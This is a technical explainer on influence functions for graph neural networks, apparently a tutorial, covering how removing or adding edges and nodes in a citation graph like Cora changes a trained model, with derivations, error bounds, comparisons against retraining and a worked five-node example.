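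The estimate understates the change because it uses the Hessian of all four examples. Without the number 10, the objective (still divided by 4) has a Hessian of 3/4, and $-1.5$ divided by $3/4$ is $-2$, the exact change. With this correction, the influence function becomes a Newton step, a single step of Newton's method for finding a minimum. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that the Newton step is exact for any quadratic loss, and that influence functions often significantly underestimate the effect of removal, especially in models with many parameters. But the Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every removal, while an influence function can use the same one for all of them.

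### From parameters to a prediction

Most people care less about the parameters than about some output $f$, such as the probability of the class "theory" for a test paper or the total loss on a set of papers. The chain rule gives

$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

The sign of an influence score depends on how influence is defined. Zhu and Cangelosi define it as the effect of giving a training example more weight, so a positive influence on the test loss means the example is harmful. Chen and colleagues define it as the effect of removing an element, so a positive influence means the element is helpful, because the loss would rise without it.

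Computing $H^{-1}$ is the expensive part. With $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and Zhu and Cangelosi put the cost of inverting it at about $p^3$ operations. For a million parameters, the table alone would have a trillion entries. There are two ways to save work. If only one output $f$ is of interest, one can compute the vector $H^{-1}\nabla f$ once and then multiply it by the gradient of each training example, which is cheap. And the vector itself can be computed without ever writing down $H$. LiSSA, one of the methods that Zhu and Cangelosi review, starts from $r_0 = v$ and repeats

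$$r_t = v + (I - \alpha H)\,r_{t-1},$$

where $v$ is the gradient to be multiplied and $\alpha$ is a small step size. Each repetition needs only the product of $H$ with a vector, which costs about as much as a gradient or somewhat more. If $\alpha$ is small enough, $\alpha r_t$ approaches $H^{-1}v$. With one parameter, $H = 0.5$, $\alpha = 1$ and $v = 1$, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, which is $1/0.5$. For large networks the method can take thousands of repetitions.

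### Why a graph breaks the formula

The derivation assumes that removing example $i$ leaves the loss on every other example unchanged as a function of the parameters. This is true of separate photographs, but in Cora the loss at a training paper depends on the words of the papers around it, so deleting one link can change the losses at several training papers. A link also has no loss term of its own, so it isn't clear what to subtract from the objective.

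Chen and colleagues describe two ways in which deleting a link changes the representations. It blocks every message that would have passed along that link, including messages bound for more distant papers. It also changes the weights of other links, because those weights depend on how many links each paper has. In the earlier example of a paper with four links, a neighbour with two links had a weight of 0.26. If the paper loses one of its other links, that weight rises to $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 3} \approx 0.29$, and the weight of the paper's own vector rises from 1/5 to 1/4. The words of the remaining neighbours now count for more, even though those papers and their links haven't changed.

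With two rounds of message passing, deleting a link can change the representation of any paper within two steps of either end. An average Cora paper has 37 papers within that distance, and about one paper in twenty is a training paper. A typical deletion therefore changes only a few of the 140 loss terms.

### Simple Graph Convolution

To adapt the formula, Chen and colleagues use a simpler network, Simple Graph Convolution (SGC), which Felix Wu and colleagues introduced in 2019. SGC is a GCN without the ReLU step between layers. Without that step, the parameter matrices of the layers merge into a single matrix $W$, and the network becomes

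$$P = \mathrm{softmax}(ZW + b), \qquad Z = \hat A^{k} X,$$

where $k$ is the number of rounds of message passing and $b$ holds one extra parameter per class. On Cora, $W$ and $b$ have $1{,}433 \cdot 7 + 7 = 10{,}038$ parameters in total.

All the message passing is in $Z$, which contains no parameters and can be computed before training starts. Each training paper $v$ then becomes an ordinary example, with a row $z_v$ of $Z$ as its features and $y_v$ as its label, and the model is a logistic regression on these examples. Its loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't also global. With regularisation, the loss has exactly one minimum, unlike that of a GCN. Training twice on the same graph therefore gives the same parameters, and any difference after leave-one-out retraining is due to the removal.

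The simplification reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, on the usual test datasets. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, SGC classified 81.0% of Cora's test papers correctly and the GCN 81.4%. On PubMed, a graph of 19,717 medical papers, SGC scored 78.9% and the GCN 79.0%. On CiteSeer, which has 3,327 computer-science papers, SGC did better, with 71.9% to the GCN's 70.1%.

The gradients are also simple. If the model gives paper $v$ a probability $p_{v,c}$ for class $c$, the gradient with respect to that class's column of $W$ is

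$$(p_{v,c} - \mathbb{1}[y_v = c])\; z_v.$$

If the model already assigns a probability of 0.99 to a training paper's correct class, that paper's gradient is very small, because no factor multiplying $z_v$ exceeds 0.01 in size. Changing the paper's representation then has little effect on the parameters unless the change makes the model much less certain of the correct class.

### Removing an edge

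Let $z_v$ be the representation of training paper $v$ in the original graph and $z'_v$ its representation after the deletion of an edge. Retraining on the edited graph minimises an objective in which $\ell(z'_v, y_v)$ takes the place of $\ell(z_v, y_v)$ for every affected paper. Chen and colleagues treat each replacement as the removal of one example, with features $z_v$, and the addition of another, with features $z'_v$ and the same label. Both operations have known influences. Removing the old example contributes $+\frac1N H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_v, y_v)$, and adding the new one contributes $-\frac1N H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z'_v, y_v)$. Summing over the training papers gives the estimated effect of deleting edge $e$:

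$$\hat\theta_{-e} - \hat\theta \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\sum_{v \in V_{\text{train}}}\big[\nabla\ell(z'_v, y_v) - \nabla\ell(z_v, y_v)\big].$$

All gradients are taken at the original parameters $\hat\theta$. The preprint prints this formula with the correct sign but again without $1/N$. The terms for papers whose representation doesn't change are zero, so the computation for one edge is short:

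1. Train SGC on the original graph, and compute $H$ and its inverse once for all edges.
2. Delete the edge, update the weights in $\hat A$, and recompute the representations of the training papers within $k$ steps.
3. For each of these papers, compute the gradient with the new representation and subtract the gradient with the old one.
4. Add up the differences and multiply by $-\frac1N H^{-1}$.

The new representations are exact, including the effect of the changed weights. Only the distance the minimum moves is approximated. This approximation should be good if $z'_v$ is close to $z_v$, because the removed and added examples then have nearly the same curvature and the Hessian hardly changes. When an independent example is removed, no added example offsets the lost curvature, as the example with four numbers showed.

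The same formula also estimates the effect of training with an added edge. Adding the edge to the graph gives a new set of representations $z'_v$, and the derivation does not require these to come from a deletion.

The formula produces a change in parameters. Combining this change with $\nabla f(\hat\theta)$, as for independent examples, gives the parameter-shift effect, which is the part of the output's change that comes from training on a different graph. Heo and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't capture how messages change when the edge is also missing at prediction time.

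### Removing a node

"Removing a paper from the training data" could mean three things on a graph. One could drop the paper's label from the loss but leave the paper in the graph, so its words still affect its neighbours' representations. One could cut all its links but keep its label, so it remains a training example represented only by its own words. Or one could do both, which comes closest to a graph in which the paper never existed.

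Here $g_v = \nabla\ell(z_v, y_v)$ is the gradient for training paper $v$ before the change, and $g'_v$ is its gradient after the links of paper $i$ are cut. Multiplying an entry in either of the last two columns by $\frac1N H^{-1}$ gives the estimated change in the parameters.

| Change to paper $i$ | If $i$ is a labelled training paper | If $i$ is unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Drop its loss term | $g_i$ | $0$ |
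| Cut its links | $-\sum_{v}(g'_v - g_v)$ | $-\sum_{v}(g'_v - g_v)$ |
| Do both | $g_i - \sum_{v \neq i}(g'_v - g_v)$ | $-\sum_{v}(g'_v - g_v)$ |

The sums run over the training papers. For a labelled paper, the last row isn't the sum of the two rows above it, because adding them would remove the paper's old loss term twice and put the isolated version of the paper into the training set. The main text of the preprint by Chen and colleagues includes paper $i$ in the sum, while the proof in the appendix correctly omits it. Both versions print the first term with a minus sign, but it should be positive.

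These errors are probably only in the printed formulas. Chen and colleagues tested the case in the first row of the table, where only a loss term is dropped, and found a strong positive correlation between their estimates and the results of retraining. If their code had used the wrong sign, that correlation should have been negative.

The last column shows that an unlabelled paper can have influence, whereas removing an unlabelled example from a dataset of independent examples changes nothing. Antonelli and Bojchevski (2025) also note in *Node-Level Data Valuation on Graphs* that both labelled and unlabelled nodes influence a GNN. In Cora, training does not use the labels of 95% of the papers, though papers far from every training paper have little or no influence.

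### How large can the error be?

Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between the estimated change in the parameters and the change that retraining would produce. They do this by adding a bound on the distance from the retrained parameters to the Newton step and a bound on the distance from the Newton step to the influence estimate. Let $g = \sum_v (g'_v - g_v)$ be the total change in the gradient after an edge is deleted, and let $C$ be an upper limit on how quickly the Hessian can change as the parameters move.

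The theorem also contains the curvature of a single paper's loss in its flattest direction. For SGC on Cora this is zero, because one paper's loss curves in at most six of the 10,038 directions. With that value, and with the missing factor $1/N$ restored, the bound becomes

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{C\,\|g\|^2}{N^2\lambda^3} + \frac{\|g\|}{N\lambda}.$$

The bound is low when regularisation is strong, the curvature varies little, and the deletion hardly changes the gradients of the training papers. Halving $\lambda$ doubles the second term and multiplies the first by eight. In the printed version, $N$ cancels out, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the bound is unrelated to the number of training nodes. With the factor restored, the bound shrinks as $N$ grows if $g$ stays the same. An older bound on the Newton step's error, which Rubinstein and Hopkins restate, leads to the same $N^2\lambda^3$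 in the first term.

The bound alone can't rule out that an estimate is completely wrong, because it always allows an error at least as large as the estimate. The curvature is at least $\lambda$ in every direction, so the length of the estimate $\frac1N H^{-1}g$ is at most $\|g\|/(N\lambda)$, which is the second term of the bound. The bound is more useful as a guide to what makes the error grow.

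Rubinstein and Hopkins criticise earlier guarantees of this kind because they assume strong convexity everywhere, which often fails in practice, and because their bounds are far too pessimistic. Regularisation makes the assumption true for SGC, but guarantees a curvature of only $\lambda$. Rubinstein and Hopkins derive much sharper results for logistic regression on $n$ examples with $d$ random Gaussian features. When one example is removed, the Newton step has an error of order $d/n^2$ and the influence function has an error of order $d^{3/2}/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 features, the Newton step would be roughly ten times as accurate. But these results require $d$ to be much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Cora has 1,433 features and 140 training examples, so evidence that the estimates work there must come from experiments.

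### Comparing the estimates with retraining

Chen and colleagues made that comparison on Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer. For each graph, they estimated how the total loss on the validation papers would change if they dropped a training paper's loss term, deleted an edge, or removed a training paper completely. They then carried out each removal, retrained SGC and measured the actual change. The Spearman correlations between the estimated and actual changes ranged from 0.847 to 0.981, where 1 means that both rank the removals in the same order.

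That is strong evidence that the method can rank edges and nodes by their influence on an SGC model. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are the right size, since halving all of them, or leaving out $1/N$, wouldn't change a Spearman correlation. The plots help somewhat. For CiteSeer, Chen and colleagues report that edges between papers with many links lie relatively close to the line where the estimated and actual changes are equal. But those edges have little influence, so both numbers are close to zero and a large gap would be surprising.

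The description of the experiment doesn't specify whether the retrained model is evaluated on the original graph or the edited one. The estimate covers only the shift in the model's parameters, so high correlations would be easier to explain if the original graph was used. If the edited graph was used, high correlations would mean that cutting the messages to the validation papers barely changed the ranking.

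Three larger graphs had too many edges to test them all. WikiCS has 216,123 edges between computer-science articles on Wikipedia, and two graphs of Amazon products have 245,861 (computers) and 119,081 (photographic goods). Chen and colleagues retrained after deleting each of 10,000 randomly chosen edges per graph, 4% to 8% of the total, and again found that the estimates correlated highly with the actual changes. They got a similar result when they added 10,000 random new edges to Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer, one at a time.

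For a model as simple as SGC, the time saved is modest. Estimating the influence of every edge in Cora took 25 seconds, while retraining for every edge took 371. The times were 35 and 900 seconds on PubMed, and 46 and 746 seconds on CiteSeer. Retraining is therefore practical for ranking Cora's existing edges. The time saved matters more for edges that could be added. Cora has about 3.66 million pairs of unconnected papers, and at the reported speeds, estimating the influence of an edge between each pair would take about five hours, while retraining would take almost three days.

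Removing several edges at once makes the estimates worse. Chen and colleagues assume that the influence of deleting several edges is the sum of their separate influences. They tested this by deleting random sets of 2 to 350 edges from Cora, with 5,000 sets of each size. The estimates stayed highly correlated with the actual changes but fell further short of them as the sets grew. *RGE*, a 2023 paper on repairing noisy graphs, argues that scores for single edges miss the strong interactions that can occur between connected edges.

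Weaker regularisation also made the estimates less accurate. When Chen and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ on CiteSeer, the Spearman correlation for edges fell, as the error bound had suggested. The likely reason is that $\lambda$ provides the loss's only curvature in most directions. SGC has 22,224 parameters on CiteSeer, but the 120 training papers can curve the loss in at most 600 directions. In all the others, multiplying by $H^{-1}$ means dividing by $\lambda$, so when $\lambda$ is small, even a slight change in the gradient from deleting an edge produces a large estimated change in the parameters. Retraining would move the parameters less, because the new representation adds some curvature in that direction. The influence function misses this curvature because it uses the Hessian from before the deletion.

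## How accurate are influence estimates for non-linear networks?

Influence functions suit SGC because its regularised loss has only one minimum. A GCN has a ReLU step and a second parameter matrix between the words and the output, so its loss can have many minima. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, reports that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice. Estimates for a GCN can still be accurate, but usually for a quantity other than the result of leave-one-out retraining.

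### Where the convex derivation fails

A two-parameter network with output $w_1w_2$ and loss $\frac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$ shows the problem. Every pair of parameters whose product is 1 is a minimum, so the result of training depends on where it starts. At the minimum $(1,1)$, the Hessian $H$ has curvatures 2 and 0, so $H^{-1}$ doesn't exist. At $(0.5,0.5)$, where training might stop early, the curvatures are 0.75 and −0.25. The inverse exists there, but the influence formula moves the parameters the wrong way along the direction with negative curvature.

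A two-layer GCN on Cora has the same problem on a larger scale. With 16 numbers per node in the middle layer, it has 23,040 parameters but only 140 labelled papers to fit them to. Reordering the 16 numbers changes the parameters but not the predictions, so a typical minimum is one of about 21 trillion equivalent minima.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant $\delta$ to every curvature before inverting. In the small example, $\delta = 0.3$ turns −0.25 into 0.05. The curvature is now positive, but dividing by 0.05 makes the estimated change in that direction 20 times as large as the gradient. Larger values of $\delta$ give more stable estimates but have a drawback, described below.

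### Five sources of disagreement

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divide the disagreement between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. They call three of the parts gaps, because these come from solving a different problem, and they call the other two parts errors.

The warm-start gap arises because the result of retraining can depend on where it begins. Suppose a model has parameters $a$ and $b$ and two training examples, one that requires $a+b=2$ and another that requires $a=2$. Training from $(0,0)$ ends at $(2,0)$. Removing the second example makes every point with $a+b=2$ a minimum. Retraining from $(2,0)$, a warm start, then changes nothing, while retraining from $(0,0)$, a cold start, leads to $(1,1)$. The influence function estimates no change because both examples have zero gradient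 at $(2,0)$. This estimate is exactly right for the warm start but misses the fall in $a$ from 2 to 1 after a cold start.

Damping causes the proximity gap because it has the same effect as penalising distance from the trained parameters, which ordinary retraining doesn't do. In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing the 10 changes the best parameter by −2. The influence function estimates a change of −1.5 without damping and −1 with $\delta = 0.5$.

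The non-convergence gap arises when training stops early. Suppose that training on the four numbers stopped at 3 instead of 4. Removing the 10 and training to the end gives 2, a change of only −1, because the extra training alone would have raised the parameter by 1. Bae and colleagues consider this effect a nuisance and argue that influence functions may be more useful than retraining in this respect.

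The remaining two parts are the linearisation error, from extrapolating along a straight line, and the solver error, from computing the inverse only approximately.

### The proximal Bregman response function

If the three gaps reflect a different problem, one can write that problem down and measure how well influence functions solve it. Bae and colleagues call its solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, and let $h_j(\theta)$ be the network's raw outputs for example $j$, before softmax. For the removal of example $i$, the PBRF is the $\theta$ that minimises

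$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} D_j\big(h_j(\theta),\,h_j(\theta_s)\big)\;-\;\frac1N\,\ell_i(\theta)\;+\;\frac{\delta}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2.$$

The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to what they were. It uses the Bregman divergence,

$$D_j(h,h_s)=\ell_j(h)-\ell_j(h_s)-\nabla\ell_j(h_s)^\top(h-h_s),$$

which is the height of the loss above its tangent at the old output. For a loss that is convex in the outputs, such as cross-entropy, this is zero at the old output and never negative. With cross-entropy, the true label cancels out, and the term amounts to training with the network's old probabilities as targets. If the network gave a training paper's correct class a probability of 0.7, ordinary training would keep pushing that towards 1, while this term holds it at 0.7.

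The second term rewards a higher loss on the removed example, so the network fits that example less closely. The third is the damping penalty. Without the second term, $\theta_s$ would already minimize the objective, even if training had stopped early.

For the four numbers with training stopped at 3 and no damping, the average divergence is $\frac12(\theta-3)^2$. Removing the 10 moves the parameter to 0.67, a change of −2.33, while the influence function estimates a change of −1.75. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped estimate as the exact influence for the PBRF. It is exact for a tiny change in an example's weight, but for full removal it has a linearisation error, which here is the gap between −1.75 and −2.33.

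Bae and colleagues tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits. They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three kinds of actual change. The table gives the Pearson correlations for a fully connected network (MLP) and four convolutional ones:

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
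| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, unrelated numbers would often have a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction, so differences within the first two columns mean little. The high correlations with the PBRF are much too large to be chance, but the ranking of examples was less accurate in some networks. LeNet's Spearman correlation with the PBRF was 0.52, so a few examples with large effects may account for much of its 0.93.

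For logistic regression, all five sources of disagreement were small, as the convex theory predicts. In an MLP, stronger weight decay during training reduced all of them. Increasing the damping $\delta$ reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. A larger $\delta$ can therefore bring influence estimates closer to the PBRF while moving the PBRF further from the result of retraining.

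### Adapting it to edges

An edge has no loss term of its own, so Heo and colleagues replace $\ell_i$ with the difference that the edit makes to the losses of all the training nodes. Let $G'$ be the graph after an edge deletion or insertion. Their edge-edit PBRF minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{v} D_v\big(h_v(\theta,G),h_v(\theta_s,G)\big)+\frac{\delta}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2+\frac1N\sum_{v}\big[\ell_v(\theta,G')-\ell_v(\theta,G)\big],$$

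where $v$ runs over the training nodes. They interpret the last term as favouring parameters that predict well on the edited graph and badly on the original.

Expanding the divergence makes this less strange. It contains $\ell_v(\theta,G)$ with a plus sign, which cancels the same loss in the last term. Apart from a constant, what remains is

$$\frac1N\sum_{v}\big[\ell_v(\theta,G')-s_v^\top h_v(\theta,G)\big]+\frac{\delta}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2,$$

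where $s_v$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the old outputs. For a GCN, $s_v$ is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct class. If the network fits every training paper perfectly, $s_v$ is zero, and the objective is the ordinary training loss on the edited graph plus damping. The edge-edit PBRF is therefore close to resumed training on $G'$, with a correction for unfinished training and a penalty for moving far.

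Linearising the objective gives the estimated parameter shift:

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\frac1N\,\Gamma^{-1}\sum_v\big[\nabla\ell_v(\theta_s,G')-\nabla\ell_v(\theta_s,G)\big].$$

This is the formula for SGC with the matrix $\Gamma$ in place of the Hessian. (Some formulas in Heo and colleagues' appendix have the opposite sign, but those in the main text are correct.) $\Gamma$ is the damped Gauss–Newton matrix,

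$$\Gamma=\frac1N\sum_v J_v^\top C_v J_v+\delta I.$$

$J_v$ contains the rate at which each output for node $v$ changes with each parameter, and $C_v$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out the curvature of the network itself, which can make the Hessian's curvatures negative. In the two-parameter example at $(0.5,0.5)$, the Gauss–Newton curvatures before damping are 0.5 and 0, while the Hessian's are 0.75 and −0.25. Because the Gauss–Newton curvatures are never negative, any positive $\delta$ makes the damped matrix invertible.

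$\delta$ supplies the only curvature in most directions, as regularisation does in SGC. For the two-layer GCN on Cora, this is true of at least 22,200 of the 23,040 directions.

To avoid inverting $\Gamma$, Heo and colleagues use LiSSA, the iterative method described earlier. For each product of $\Gamma$ with a vector $r$, they compute $J_v r$, then multiply it by $C_v$ and then by $J_v^\top$. They allow up to 10,000 repetitions.

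Even 10,000 repetitions of LiSSA may be too few when damping is weak. If the largest curvature is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.0001, the lowest value they tried, LiSSA reaches only 63% of the correct value in a flat direction after that many repetitions. With $\delta=0.001$, it reaches over 99.9%. Bae and colleagues point out that stopping LiSSA early acts like additional damping.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) estimates how losses vary together across parameter values near the trained ones, which avoids inverting the Hessian. It reports state-of-the-art accuracy in predicting the results of retraining experiments.

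### Validation on GCN, GAT and ChebNet

Heo and colleagues add an estimate of the message-propagation effect to the parameter shift. They then predict how editing a single edge changes the loss on the validation papers and two measures of common problems in deep GNNs.

Over-squashing occurs when a network compresses information from many distant nodes so much that little of it arrives. To measure it in a network with $L$ layers, Heo and colleagues take each node in turn, zero the features of all nodes exactly $L$ steps away, and record how far the chosen node's representation moves. They then add up these distances. A low total means that distant nodes have little effect.

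Over-smoothing occurs when repeated message passing makes the nodes' representations too similar. Dirichlet energy measures this as the average squared distance between the representations of linked nodes, and a lower value means more smoothing.

The tests used Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and two graphs of Wikipedia pages, Chameleon and Squirrel. The networks were a four-layer GCN, a two-layer graph attention network (GAT) and a two-layer ChebNet, an older type of GNN that can combine information from nodes several steps away in one layer. Heo and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 possible edits of each kind. Cora has fewer than 10,000 links, so fewer deletions were possible there.

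On Cora with the four-layer GCN, the correlation between predicted and actual changes reached 0.95. In experiments with other datasets and networks, it stayed above 0.8 for both insertions and deletions. The earlier graph influence function, which Heo and colleagues call GIF, had correlations of only 0.09 for over-squashing and 0.14 for Dirichlet energy.

### Each method had its own target

Heo and colleagues measured the "actual" change differently for the two methods. For their own, they fine-tuned the trained parameters on the edge-edit PBRF objective. For GIF, they retrained on the edited graph from the original network's initial parameters. The 0.95 therefore shows that their formula predicts the result of this fine-tuning, but not that it predicts full retraining equally well.

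The change of target could explain much of the difference. In Bae and colleagues' experiment with ResNet-20, the same influence estimates correlated 0.09 with cold-start retraining and 0.81 with the PBRF.

Another likely cause of GIF's low scores is that it estimates only the parameter shift. Deleting an edge also changes over-squashing and Dirichlet energy even if the parameters stay the same. The scores thus combine the effects of non-convexity, missing message propagation and a harder target. Scoring both methods against both targets would help separate these causes, but the paper reports only two of the four combinations.

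Some evidence suggests that the newer estimates are useful when a network is actually retrained. Heo and colleagues edited Cora to reduce the predicted validation loss, then trained GCNs on the result. Average test accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.1%, compared with 80.9% for edits chosen with GIF. However, they made many edits at once, and an average improvement doesn't show how accurate the prediction was for any single edge.

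### Which retraining does a score describe?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence score has no definite meaning until one specifies the behaviour to measure, the change to the training data, and the training process that follows. They distinguish specification mismatch, where two methods estimate different quantities, from approximation error, where a method estimates its target quantity badly.

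They tested this on images of clothing with regularised logistic regression. The model has a single minimum, so differences between rankings can't come from reaching different minima. They also ran a smaller check with a convolutional network (CNN) on photographs. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

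| Choice that differs | Comparison | Logistic regression | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and margin over the best wrong class | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Behaviour | Loss and raw score of the class | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Data change | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Data change | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.96 | 0.97 |
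| Training process | One gradient step and inverse Hessian | 0.04 | 0.06 |

A $\tau$ of 0.04 means that the two rankings put 52% of pairs in the same order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Logistic regression is convex, so local minima cannot be the cause of this disagreement.

The CNN's results for removal look like an extreme case of the non-convergence gap. Removing an example and giving it extra weight should have opposite effects. After Li and colleagues reversed one of the signs to account for this, the signs agreed for only 5% of the examples at an extra weight of 0.001. That would happen if the network hadn't finished training and further optimisation changed the loss in the same direction in both cases.

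The choice of which behaviour to measure also affects practical results. When Li and colleagues used LiSSA to find mislabelled images, measuring the correct class's raw score instead of the loss lowered the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.54 to 0.42. For TracIn, a method that adds up gradient similarities during training, the same change raised it from 0.35 to 0.60. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) instead measures how much uncertainty about a prediction rises when training data are missing.

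Li and colleagues' three choices apply directly to a citation in Cora, although they didn't test graphs. The behaviour could be the predicted probability of "theory" for one paper or the loss on 500 validation papers. The citation could be missing only during training or also when the network makes its prediction. Training could restart from new random parameters or the original initial ones, or continue from the trained network.

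By this standard, Heo and colleagues were right to test their formula against the PBRF, because that comparison isolates approximation error. But the result doesn't show how the network would have developed if the link had never existed. Early in training, a link might affect which minimum the network moves towards, and fine-tuning from the finished network could miss that effect completely.

### The random seed

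Retraining from scratch also requires choosing a random seed. *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) finds that GCNs and GATs trained repeatedly on the same data can differ significantly in their individual predictions, even when their overall accuracy is similar. The causes include the random initial parameters and the order in which a graphics processor carries out parallel operations, which can vary even when the seed is the same. Settings that improved accuracy almost always reduced instability too.

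There seems to be no published measurement of how much the effect of deleting a single edge varies with a GNN's random seed. The variation in overall scores across seeds gives a rough idea of how hard that effect is to measure. *Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) reports results for its own graph model, trained with three seeds on five datasets. The standard deviation across seeds was between 0.25 and 0.50 points, with the same split into training and test nodes each time.

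Suppose that a GCN's test accuracy on Cora had a standard deviation of 0.4 points across training runs, and that deleting a link changed the average accuracy by 0.1 points, or one of the 1,000 test papers. An experimenter would need about 128 runs with the link and 128 without it for that change to be twice its standard error. Using the same seeds for both sets would reduce the number of runs needed if the paired runs stayed similar. Measuring loss instead of accuracy would also help, because the loss can change even when the predicted classes don't.

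Li and colleagues allow for this randomness by defining influence as an average over training runs. Fine-tuning a single network avoids most of the noise, but the result applies only to that network. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) similarly separates variation due to the original training seed from variation due to the removal seed in methods that try to remove data from a trained model. Repeating only the removal on one trained network can't reveal the variation from the original training.

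## Why can the same edge get two different scores?

An edge in a shared graph is used in both training and prediction, so it can affect the same output in two ways, and the two effects may differ in size and even in sign. An explainer can therefore show that the edge raises a prediction while an influence function shows that it lowers it, and both scores can be correct.

### Splitting a deletion into two effects

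Write $\theta$ for the parameters that training produces on the full graph $G$, and $\theta'$ for those it produces on $G'$, the same graph without the edge. If the edge had never existed, the output would be $f(\theta', G')$ instead of $f(\theta, G)$. The difference is

$$f(\theta',G')-f(\theta,G)=\underbrace{f(\theta,G')-f(\theta,G)}_{\text{message propagation}}+\underbrace{f(\theta',G)-f(\theta,G)}_{\text{parameter shift}}+\text{interaction}.$$

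The message-propagation effect is the change in the output from deleting the edge while the parameters stay fixed. The parameter-shift effect is the change from training without the edge and then restoring it for the prediction. The interaction is the rest of the total change, and it is zero if deleting the edge changes the retrained network's output by the same amount as the original network's.

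Heo and colleagues arrive at the two effects through the chain rule. They give the edge an adjustable weight, so that $\epsilon = 0$ leaves the graph as it is and $\epsilon = -1/N$ deletes the edge. Both arguments of $f$ then depend on $\epsilon$, and the derivative has one term for each:

$$\frac{d f(\theta_\epsilon, G^\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta f^\top\,\frac{\partial \theta_\epsilon}{\partial \epsilon}}_{\text{parameter shift}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^\epsilon}\,\frac{\partial A^\epsilon}{\partial \epsilon}}_{\text{message propagation}}.$$

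Multiplying by $-1/N$ gives the estimate for a full deletion. The interaction doesn't appear because a derivative describes a tiny change, for which the product of two small effects is negligible, but a full deletion may not be that small.

For an edge between $u$ and $v$, the message-propagation term is $-(\partial f/\partial A_{uv} + \partial f/\partial A_{vu})$. One backward pass through the trained network gives this term for every edge at once, and one more run of the network gives the exact effect of a single edge. Ying and colleagues had already used nearly the same gradient as a baseline for GNNExplainer, so half of the newer influence function is an established way of explaining a fixed network.

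The influence function of Chen and colleagues estimates only the parameter-shift effect. Fixed-parameter explainers never change $\theta$, so they deal only with message propagation. But not all of them estimate the effect of deleting one edge. GNNExplainer, for instance, finds its masks by searching over all the edges jointly.

### An example with five nodes

An edge can get opposite scores even in a network with a single parameter, $w$. Suppose the network's prediction for node $v$ is $w \cdot s_v$, where $s_v$ is the node's own feature plus its neighbours' features. The graph has the edges a–d, a–t and t–c. Nodes a and b have training labels, and t is the test node.

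| Node | Feature | Neighbours | $s$ | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | d, t | 3 | 3 |
| b | 2 | none | 2 | 4 |
| t | 1 | a, c | 3 | none |
| c | 1 | t | 2 | none |
| d | 1 | a | 2 | none |

Training chooses the $w$ that minimises $\frac12(3w-3)^2+\frac12(2w-4)^2$, which is

$$w=\frac{3\cdot 3+2\cdot 4}{3^2+2^2}=\frac{17}{13}\approx 1.31.$$

Fitting node a alone would give $w=1$ and fitting node b alone would give $w=2$, so fitting both gives a value in between. The prediction for t is $3 \cdot 17/13 \approx 3.92$.

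Deleting t–c lowers $s_t$ from 3 to 2. It doesn't change the sums at a and b, so retraining would give the same $w$. The prediction falls to 2.62, and the whole change of −1.31 comes from message propagation.

Deleting a–d leaves $s_t$ at 3 but lowers $s_a$ from 3 to 2. Node a now requires $w=1.5$ instead of 1, and it also counts for less in the compromise because its sum is smaller. Both changes push $w$ up, to

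$$w'=\frac{2\cdot 3+2\cdot 4}{2^2+2^2}=\frac{14}{8}=1.75.$$

The prediction for t rises to 5.25, a change of +1.33. All of it comes from retraining.

Deleting a–t lowers both sums, so the result depends on when the edge is missing:

| | Prediction with a–t | Prediction without a–t |
|---|---|---|
| Training with a–t | 3.92 | 2.62 |
| Training without a–t | 5.25 | 3.50 |

The complete split for all three edges is:

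| Deleted edge | Message propagation | Parameter shift | Interaction | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t–c | −1.31 | 0 | 0 | −1.31 |
| a–d | 0 | +1.33 | 0 | +1.33 |
| a–t | −1.31 | +1.33 | −0.44 | −0.42 |

With the parameters fixed, the edge a–t adds 1.31 to the prediction for t. Including the edge in training lowered that prediction by 1.33 because it kept $w$ low.

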